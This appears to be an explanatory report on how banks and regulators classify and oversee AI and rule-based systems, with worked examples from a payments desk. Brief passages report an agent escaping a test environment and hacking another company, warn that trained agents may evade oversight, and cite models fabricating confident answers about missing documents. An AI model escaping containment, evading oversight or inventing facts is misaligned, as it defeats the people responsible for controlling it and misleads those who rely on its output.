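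Article 50 is the part of the Act most likely to affect versions A and B now. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to make generated content detectable as artificial by software. Version B writes to customers, so they need to be told that it is AI. Version A writes only for a clerk, who presumably knows, but its summaries are generated text, so the bank would have to check whether the Act's exception for assistive editing covers them. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on these duties and on high-risk classification.

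### How US bank supervisors divide the same systems

US bank supervision draws its lines elsewhere. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out the scope in three parts:

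- It covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.
- It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind its design or use.
- It leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

This guidance would cover version C's fraud model, which turns payment data into a quantitative estimate, but not its 5,000-euro limit, which is a deterministic rule. Whether it would cover the 0.80 cut-off is less clear, because a bank would normally choose the cut-off by statistically comparing the frauds caught with the honest payments held. It makes sense to review the cut-off together with the fraud model.

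A large expert system may count as AI in the EU because it reasons from encoded knowledge. But under the US guidance, it isn't a model if it contains only deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

The guidance has little force of its own. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more guarded, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

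Bank regulators still supervise generative and agentic AI, although the guidance leaves both out. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and had also asked about vendors, client data and "kill switches". Its unnamed sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including those for outside suppliers and consumer protection. But banks had no document describing what examiners would look for in an agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, complained that banks had to work this out themselves.

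The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) reports that it targets generative and agentic systems, leaves traditional models under the earlier guidance, and scales controls to the possible consequences of a failure. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains that it creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't intend it as a compulsory self-assessment for banks. Only the OCC issued it, so it doesn't bind examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

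In April the three agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC published alone. That request mentions agentic AI, but it is about how examiners should review banks' information technology.

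### Why US documents now refer to "Super Intelligence"

The title of the OCC's framework comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order in full. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. It doesn't require them to alter older regulations or contracts, and it doesn't change statutes.

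The order gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). That definition broadly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but in a US agency document the term can now cover a fraud-detection model or a tool that drafts emails.

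The order also required the president's science and technology adviser to send the president proposed legislative language for a new definition within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. It did not require the draft to be made public, and the White House does not appear to have published one by early December. A draft would have no legal effect until Congress or the president acted on it.

For compliance teams, the change mainly makes documents harder to find. The OCC's April guidance uses "AI" and its November framework uses "SI", so a search for either term alone will miss one of them. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, warns that federal language may also diverge from state laws, industry standards and companies' own policies, which still refer to AI.

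### Rules that depend on the decision

Some laws apply regardless of the technology. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

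The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of this article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies that score to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It argued that it only prepared the score and that the lender made the decision.

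The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA's view would have left the applicant without a remedy, because the lender would have owed an explanation it couldn't give and SCHUFA, which had the information, would have had no duty to share it.

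This reasoning applies however SCHUFA computed the score. It would apply equally to a table of points that an analyst wrote by hand, which the AI Act might not cover at all. It also means that Article 22 can apply to a system even when a person carries out the last step. If a supplier sold the bank its fraud scores and clerks held every payment that scored above 0.80, the supplier might be the one making the decision.

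The consequences of a payment decision determine whether it is serious enough for Article 22. A one-hour hold on a 60-euro purchase probably isn't serious enough, but refusing to refund 4,000 euros to a customer who then can't pay her rent could be.

California takes a similar approach. Its privacy agency's regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 if they use such technology for significant decisions, which are decisions to provide or deny lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. They must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how they reached a decision, and in many cases let people opt out.

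Even a spreadsheet can count if it replaces a person's judgment. A decision is exempt from the regulations only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision, so approving every output automatically isn't enough.

California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of the information a bank holds about its retail customers, so the regulations would mostly not apply to the payments desk. They would still apply to the bank's software for screening job applicants, because applicants aren't customers.

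### The three versions under each regime

The table applies these rules to the payments desk and assumes that the bank operates in both the EU and the United States.

| Regime | Version A: drafts summaries for a clerk | Version B: agent that issues refunds | Version C: fraud score and written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the fraud model |
| AI Act: general-purpose model duties | On the model's supplier | On the model's supplier | None |
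| AI Act: transparency duties | Marking of generated text, unless an exception applies | Customers must know they are dealing with AI; marking of generated text | None |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | No | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Unlikely, if the clerk really decides | Possible where the agent refuses a large refund | Possible where a hold has serious effects |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Outside | Outside | Fraud model covered, 5,000-euro limit excluded |
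| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| California's automated decision rules, 2027 | Mostly exempt as bank data; otherwise outside if the clerk is genuinely involved | Mostly exempt as bank data; otherwise covered if it denies a financial service | Mostly exempt as bank data; otherwise covered if a hold denies a financial service |

As the high-risk row shows, Version B isn't high-risk under the AI Act, even though it can send customers' money out of the bank without approval, because resolving payment disputes is not among the uses listed in Annex III. The OCC's framework comes closer to matching duties to a system's authority, but it is a guide for examiners, not a law.

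### The same design with a different purpose

Suppose the bank builds a copy of version C to decide on overdrafts. The new model uses the same account history and returns a score between 0 and 1, this time for the chance that the customer won't repay. Under one written rule, the system refuses any request that scores above 0.80, and under another it refuses any request above 5,000 euros from a new customer. The engineers have retrained the model on missed repayments, but the type of model, the code and the order of the steps are unchanged.

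Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The exception covers the payments desk's use of the system, but the overdraft desk's use is high-risk. Some listed systems are exempt from the high-risk category, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. That exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which includes one that scores a person's credit. The Annex III entry would not apply if the bank used the same software to score only companies.

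National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses for which duties now start on 2 December 2027. From then, the provider of the overdraft desk will need a risk management process, controls on the quality of its training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee it. The provider must also test the desk's accuracy and security, and complete a formal assessment before putting it into service. As the deployer, the bank must assess how the desk affects people's fundamental rights. If the bank built the desk itself, it has both sets of duties.

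The other regimes apply to the two desks in almost the same way. Under the US guidance, the new score is a quantitative estimate, like the old one. Article 22 of the GDPR applies more clearly than before, because the regulation lists the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant automated decision.

A bank could also move outside the fraud exception by accident. If its lending team started consulting the existing fraud score when reviewing overdrafts, the exception would not cover that use, even though the software had not changed. If the bank had bought the score from a supplier as a fraud detector, then under the AI Act the bank would count as the provider of a high-risk system, because it gave the score a new purpose.

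A bank might conclude that its credit scorecard doesn't meet the definition of an AI system and so isn't covered by the rules. Many scorecards use logistic regression, a decades-old formula that weights each fact about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the European Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". It also treats many years of established use as a sign of basic data processing.

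This argument looks weak. The paragraph's heading refers to improving mathematical optimisation, and its examples are software that speeds up weather simulations or allocates satellite bandwidth, which is very different from a score that determines whether someone gets credit. Excluding every logistic regression would also exclude many of the scorecards that legislators presumably had in mind when they put creditworthiness in Annex III. The wording is loose enough for someone to try the argument in court, but a bank that relied on it could end up running a high-risk system with none of the required controls.

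## How much human control to require, and what reviewers catch

Version B of the payments desk sends money out of the bank by itself, but the AI Act doesn't class it as high-risk. The bank has to decide for itself how closely people should control the desk. It could base this on the type of technology, with strict oversight for agents, less for fraud models and hardly any for plain rules. Or it could base it on what each system can do and how much damage a mistake would cause.

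### The case for starting from consequences

The OCC takes the second approach in Bulletin 2026-54, its November 2026 framework for examiners. It suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences of failure or misuse, how much agency the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

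The same is true at the payments desk. Suppose the bank replaced version B's language model with twenty lines of code that refund any charge appearing twice within five minutes. This simple code would refund every customer who really did buy two coffees, and a bug in the time comparison could refund thousands of people overnight. Version A can't move money, even though its model is far more complex.

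In 2024, before the current wave of agents, the OCC's acting head, Michael Hsu, compared AI in banks with electronic trading, which first gave traders information, then helped them act and finally traded for them. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he said that the risks of weak controls rise steeply at each step, and that banks should have controls and clear accountability in place before taking the next one.

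Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about European law in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to inventory fully the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, not to classify its architecture. They reason that most agents share the same architecture, a language model that calls tools, so architecture can't be the reason the law treats a refund agent differently from one that ranks job applicants. The two agents differ in their fields, their actions and whose rights those actions affect.

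Neither source fully follows its own principle. Nannini and colleagues begin their inventory only after someone has decided that the system is an agent. The OCC still uses the type of technology to decide whether its April guidance or its November framework applies. Its own example, a rules-based payment program, could fall under neither, because the April guidance does not cover it and the November framework clearly does only if the examiner calls it an agent.

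### What the type still tells a reviewer

The best reply to this argument is that consequences determine how much checking a system needs, but not what to check for. The twenty lines of refund code and the language model in version B can send the same 40 euros to the wrong person, so they need the same level of control. But unlike the model, the code is readable by a programmer and always gives the same result for the same input.

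According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC also warns that conventional validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary, or whose models change often or come from an outside supplier. It encourages tests for invented facts, hostile inputs and different behaviour on similar prompts, but these tests would not find a misplaced comparison in the refund code.

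Nannini and colleagues also list problems specific to agents. Limits on an agent's access have to be enforced outside the generative model. Reinforcement learning, which trains by rewarding results, may produce agents that evade oversight. An agent's behaviour may also drift during use, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. That conclusion depends on both the type of system and what it does.

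A bank needs both approaches because they serve different purposes. Using a system's type to set the level of human control is dangerous, because simple software with a lot of authority would then be subject to very little control.

### Knight Capital: ordinary software with market access

Knight Capital, a US broker, shows how much damage simple software can do. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock market. The program was an automated router that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It followed instructions that Knight's programmers had written, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes no learned component in it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years:

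1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was full. Nobody retested the function.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg.
4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.
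5. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer knew when to stop.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 trades per order, at a loss of roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen gave no alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading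 was heavy, which left that person working from out-of-date figures.

A bank that graded this router by its technology would have put it near the bottom of the list, but grading it by its authority to trade the firm's money, at a speed no person could follow, would have put it at the top. The SEC found that the firm lacked a control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would have caught the fault whether it came from old code, a bad model or a typing error.

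The case also supports the reply, because finding this fault in advance required retesting old code and checking each server after an installation. Tests for invented facts would not have found it. A single disaster, remembered because it was so large, also can't show how often simple software fails compared with agents.

A review that only inventories controls can miss ways the system might fail. Knight reviewed its controls, but according to the SEC (2013), which fined the firm $12 million, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and paid too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

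### A procedure for grading a system

The inventory should therefore list actions, and each entry should start from the assumption that the system gets the action wrong. The bank can grade the desk in four steps:

1. List everything the system can change outside itself, using its tools and access rights. Include refusals and delays, since a refused refund can hurt a customer more than a mistaken one.
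2. For each action, assume an error that nobody is checking for, and rate the harm it would do, whether the bank could reverse it, how fast the system could repeat it and how many people one fault could reach.
3. Choose the human control for each action from its ratings.
4. Grade again when the system gains a tool, an access right or a new purpose.

The OCC's factors overlap with these. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists consequence and reversibility, impact on customers and operations, autonomy and permissions, data sensitivity, output traceability, and whether a third party supplied the system. Speed should be rated separately because no single trade in the Knight case was a disaster.

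The OCC also offers four illustrative tiers. Jones Day describes Tier 4, the lowest, as use under human control with no customer or financial data exposed, and Tier 1 as use with significant autonomy and a possible impact on customers or finances. These tiers are useful for describing a finished system but awkward for designing one, because human control is part of what defines each tier. Using the tier to decide how much human control to require would be circular reasoning. The second step therefore assumes that nobody is checking.

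Here is how the three versions come out. The ratings are illustrative, and version B includes the 200-euro limit in its payment software.

| Version and action | Harm of one error | Can the bank undo it? | Speed | People one fault could reach | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: show a clerk a summary | Low until the clerk acts | Yes | Slow | One per case | Review of a sample afterwards |
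| B: refund up to 200 euros | Low | Sometimes, by reclaiming it | Fast | Many | Supervision with intervention, plus a daily cap |
| B: refund above 200 euros | Medium to high | Sometimes | Fast | Many | Prior approval |
| B: refuse a large refund | High | Yes, if the customer complains in time | Fast | Many | Prior approval |
| C: hold a payment | Medium, sometimes high | Partly, since a late payment stays late | Immediate | Thousands | Supervision with intervention |
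| C: let a payment through | High if it is fraud | Rarely | Immediate | Thousands | Review afterwards |

Adding the ratings into one score would be a mistake because a low rating for speed could offset irreversible harm.

Version A gets the lowest grade, although it would not qualify for the OCC's Tier 4, as Jones Day describes it, because the case file contains customer data. Version B gets a high grade because of its large refunds and refusals. Version C touches every outgoing payment, although it looks the least risky of the three because it has only one predictive model and two written rules. If a retrained model gave higher scores, the desk could hold thousands of rent and wage payments within an hour, affecting more people than version B would deal with in weeks.

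The last row also shows a limit of the procedure. Harm and reversibility both point towards prior approval for payments that version C lets through, but no bank can have a clerk approve every payment its customers make. The bank has to accept some fraud among those payments and rely on the score and the rules to select the ones a person should review.

### When each form of human control fits

Prior approval suits actions that are harmful or hard to undo, and rare enough for someone to study each one. In its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives the example of approving health insurance claims, where accuracy might matter more than speed. Requiring approval causes delays, so a customer waiting for a 300-euro refund on a Friday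 evening may not get it until Monday.

Supervision with intervention works only if the person watching can notice a problem, decide and stop the system before the damage becomes serious. A simple estimate is:

damage = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Suppose a fault made version B send ten 40-euro refunds a second. The bank would lose 24,000 euros a minute, so a supervisor who took five minutes to react would stop it after a loss of 120,000 euros. A cap of 20,000 euros a day in the payment software would stop it in 50 seconds with nobody watching. Knight had supervision, but nobody who could react fast enough and no automatic cap. Fast actions need the cap, while the supervisor handles slower problems, such as a rise in refunds to one shop.

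The usual name for this control, "human on the loop", covers very different arrangements. National Law Review reports that the OCC uses it to mean a person who actively monitors the system and can intervene in practice. Under the FSB's draft, people intervene "periodically or only where necessary", as when a chatbot alerts staff that a customer seems frustrated. In that example, nobody is watching until the chatbot sends an alert. Anyone judging a supplier's claim of human supervision should ask who is monitoring the system, including outside working hours, and what that person can stop.

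Review afterwards means a person checks completed actions, or a sample of them, and corrects the errors. It suits actions with small or reversible effects. The FSB's draft adds a way for customers to appeal, which finds errors the bank's own sample misses. Sampling is good at finding repeated faults but often misses rare ones. If 4 of 400 refunds a day are wrong and a clerk reviews 20 chosen at random each day, the sample will include a wrong one about once every five days.

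### Set triggers for approval

Most systems will need all three controls, so there must be a way to decide which control applies to each action. In October 2026 the FSB published its final guidance and called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB's reasons included feedback on the draft and growing interest in agents among financial firms. The guidance followed a series of incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

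The FSB also dropped the draft's line about treating agents as "synthetic employees". It now says firms should recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This change is sensible because a manager who trusts a new employee with small refunds after a good month is relying on what people are usually like, and a good month is weaker evidence about an agent. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB adds that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

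The FSB's guidance isn't binding, and it leaves the triggers to each firm. Its June draft suggested one based on value, with human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain amount. For version B the bank could write four:

- any refund above 200 euros
- any refund that takes a customer's total for the month above 200 euros
- any refusal of a claim above 1,000 euros
- any refund to an account that the customer added in the past week

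The second trigger covers cases that a limit on single refunds misses. The third covers an action that moves no money, so a value limit on payments would never catch it.

Like the 200-euro limit, these triggers belong in the payment software. If they were only in the agent's instructions, the model would decide whether its own action needs a reviewer.

### What studies of human review have found

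All of this depends on reviewers catching mistakes. The evidence is discouraging, though most of it comes from other settings. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

For the 1999 paper *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, and the others had only the instruments. The aid was usually right. When it failed to point out an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

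Experts make the same kind of error as students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The study did not compare these results with readings done without suggestions, so part of the drop may have other causes.

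Pooled evidence shows a smaller effect. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies in 2012 and combined the few in healthcare that had comparable data. Wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). The size of the effect depends on the task and the people, but wrong advice increases errors consistently enough that a bank shouldn't assume its clerks are an exception.

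None of these studies tested people who approve an agent's actions all day. The closest data come from programming. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission, but it gave no sample size. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

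The same study found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may not simply have grown careless. Some of them seem to have moved from prior approval to supervision with intervention. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions got through under either approach, so it's unknown whether the change made their work safer.

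### Why an approval rate says little

A 93% approval rate could mean that users click without reading, or that 93% of the requests were fine. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many requests should have been refused. The figures also come from a company that sells the agent, and they describe programmers, who can often undo a bad change to a file. They may not apply to a clerk issuing refunds, which can't always be undone.

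The approval rate would be almost useless for judging reviewers at the payments desk. Suppose a clerk receives 400 requests a day, of which four (1%) are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 396, or 99.0%. A reviewer who catches 70% of the harmful requests and never refuses a good one approves 99.3% on average. A reviewer who approves every request without looking has a rate of 100%. A manager who saw only these percentages could easily mistake the worst reviewer for a normal one.

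The FSB's draft recommends investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. That is worth doing, but where harmful requests are rare, a good reviewer will also approve almost everything unchanged. A manager would learn more from how long the reviewer spent on each request and which records they opened.

According to National Law Review, the OCC expects a reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop an action, and doesn't necessarily count clicking a button as meaningful oversight. Incentives also matter, because reviewers whose bonuses depend on clearing a queue have a reason to check less carefully. The FSB's draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions.

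### What fewer approvals would change

Capacity is the easiest of these to calculate. If the clerk reviews 400 requests in an eight-hour day with no breaks, there are 72 seconds to read each complaint, look at the account and decide. If the clerk catches 70% of the four harmful requests each day, an average of 1.2 get through, or about 300 in a year of 250 working days. The 70% is an assumption, and the studies above suggest that the rate could be much lower when the agent's explanation is convincing.

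Now suppose the triggers send only 40 requests a day to the clerk, who has 12 minutes for each, and let the other 360 through. Suppose also that three of the four harmful requests are for 1,000 euros and the fourth is for 40 euros, so the triggers catch the three large ones and miss the small one.

| Arrangement | Time per request | Catch rate | Harmful refunds that pass per day | Money lost per day |
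|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk reviews all 400 | 72 seconds | 70% | 1.2 | 912 euros |
| Clerk reviews 40 and catches more | 12 minutes | 90% | 1.3 | 340 euros |
| Clerk reviews 40 and catches no more | 12 minutes | 70% | 1.9 | 940 euros |

In the second row slightly more harmful refunds pass than in the first, but the bank loses less than half as much money because the one that always passes is small. In the third row the bank saves the clerk's time but gains almost nothing else. Fewer approvals help only if the triggers pick the right requests and the clerk uses the extra minutes to check them. If s is the share of harmful requests that reach the clerk and c is the share of those that the clerk catches, then 4 × (1 − s × c) harmful refunds pass each day. This is fewer than in the first row only if s × c exceeds 0.70. If the clerk catches 90% of the harmful requests they see, the triggers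 have to find at least 78% of all harmful requests.

Anthropic's data suggest that people needn't approve every action an agent takes, at least outside banking. In its February study, the company judged only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls to be irreversible. It had reported in October 2025 that confining its programming agent to approved files and websites cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. A payments desk would have a higher share of irreversible actions, but it would still handle many small refunds that don't need a clerk's approval.

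If each of the 40 requests takes five minutes instead of twelve, the clerk finishes them in three hours and 20 minutes and also has time that day to review a random 56 of the 360 released refunds at the same pace. On these figures, the sample would include a harmful refund about once every six working days, and each one would show the bank what its triggers are missing.

The catch rate matters most in this calculation, and the bank can measure it by planting harmful requests in the clerk's queue, set up so that approving them moves no money, and counting how many the clerk refuses. If the clerk refused 35 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. The estimate is imprecise, but it is direct evidence about this clerk and this queue, which an approval rate cannot provide.

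## Checking a generative model

Version A got the lowest risk grade of the three desks because a clerk makes every decision. But the clerk mostly works from the summary, so if it leaves out the customer's police report, the clerk may refuse a valid claim. The bank needs to know how often the summaries are wrong and in what ways.

This is harder to measure than the accuracy of version C's fraud model, because there is no later outcome to compare a summary with. Two clerks could both summarise the same file well in different words and at different lengths, so software can't judge the model's text just by comparing it with a correct version.

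Errors are also as fluent as the text around them. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, some about products that don't exist. Invented answers included details such as version numbers and quotations from manuals. Only 4% of the fabrications from the two oldest models contained any hedging, and the share was just 29% even for the three models that fabricated least.

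A wrong figure can also come from correct arithmetic. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. One question was how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, Gemini once answered 12,210. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August, so its figure covered one day too many.

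### Why the same prompt gives different text

Output varies mainly because tokens are sampled at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but the output often still differs between runs, even though many developers expect it to be identical.

Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

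The cause is the way servers share work between users:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because this is faster. The size of the batch depends on traffic.
2. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers.
3. Computers round their results, so the order matters. If a computer kept only three digits, 1,000 + 4 would round back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.
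4. If two tokens have almost the same score, this tiny difference can change which one comes out on top. The model then builds the rest of the text on that token.

A clerk's summary can therefore depend on how many strangers are using the same server.

Near-ties are uncommon, but a long text is more likely to contain one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model through 32,640 steps and found that batching changed the top token in only 62, all of them near-ties. In a test on maths problems, 53.8% of the generated texts differed somewhere when the model handled the request in a batch of 32 instead of alone. The effect disappeared at certain text lengths, so a tester who used one of those lengths would wrongly conclude that the output never varies.

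Rounding also matters at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

A bank that runs the model on its own servers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the code so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts then matched. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test, compared with 26 for the original. A bank that rents the model usually can't make this change, as *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out. The paper also lists sources of variation outside the model, such as retrieved documents. If a new letter reaches the case file between two runs, the prompt changes, so the bank should log the full prompt with each summary.

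Repeatable output helps an investigator reproduce a failure, but repeatability doesn't make the output more accurate. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test for fabricated claims, found that fabrication rates changed little across temperature settings. At temperature zero, version A might just give the same wrong date more consistently.

### Define the unacceptable outputs

Checking starts with a written list of the errors that matter for this use. For version A, the list of serious errors could be:

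- a wrong amount, date or account
- a statement that nothing in the file supports
- a reversal, such as "the customer authorised the payment" when she denied it
- a missing fact that could change the decision
- another customer's personal data

Published lists of error types are a useful start for checking a model's output. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of novels, sorts errors into eight types, including wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events. None of the eight covers omissions, which may be the worst errors for a clerk because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

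The list should also separate serious errors from trivial ones. A misspelt shop name probably won't affect a refund, but a wrong theft date could.

### Build a test set from real cases

The bank should take past case files, remove the personal details, and have experienced clerks list the facts that a good summary of each file must include. The set should contain both ordinary disputes and awkward ones, such as files with contradictory letters, poor scans or two disputes at once. Using private files also helps because the questions in a public benchmark may have ended up in a model's training data, while the bank's old disputes almost certainly haven't.

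*GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI also tests factuality on real conversations in which users flagged errors. This is a good way to collect hard cases, but it misses errors that users didn't notice. The bank would have the same problem if it tested only on summaries that clerks had complained about.

Some test files should be empty or damaged. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, warns that file uploads can fail silently. In OpenAI's own tests, its o3 model answered 86.7% of questions about images that testers had deleted. The failure has become less common, with OpenAI reporting 9% for GPT-5, a later model. But testing with an empty case file is still useful, because it takes almost no effort and any summary of the file would be entirely invented.

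### Run each case several times

Suppose the model gets the theft date wrong in one run out of five on a particular file. The chance that the error won't appear is 80% in a single run, 33% in five runs (0.8⁵), and 11% in ten.

Full Fact asked several chatbots every day when England last won a major football trophy. They correctly gave 2025 on some days and wrongly gave 2022 on others, so a tester who asked only once could have reported either result. Testers also have to decide which differences count, because "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true of Feynman, but only one of the football answers is right.

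Repeated runs don't replace new cases. Sixty files run five times each produce 300 summaries, but they still cover only sixty disputes.

### Grade the answers, then check the grader

People can grade the summaries against the full file, but this is slow. When Fan and colleagues asked two postgraduates to check just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, the work took around ten hours.

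Many testers therefore use a second model as the grader. It typically splits a text into factual claims and checks each one against the source. For example, *PRISM* (2026) prompts the grader to act as a strict auditor, count the total and unsupported claims in a summary, and return the share that are unsupported. This measure treats all claims alike, so one unsupported claim in five scores 0.2 whether it concerns the shop's name or the theft date. The bank should have the grader report each type of serious error separately.

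The model grader also makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates judge whether cited sources supported the claims attached to them. The postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and the grader agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. An older automatic method reached 81.8%. The test covered so few claims, all from one field, that the gap between the grader's agreement rate and the postgraduates' could be due to chance.

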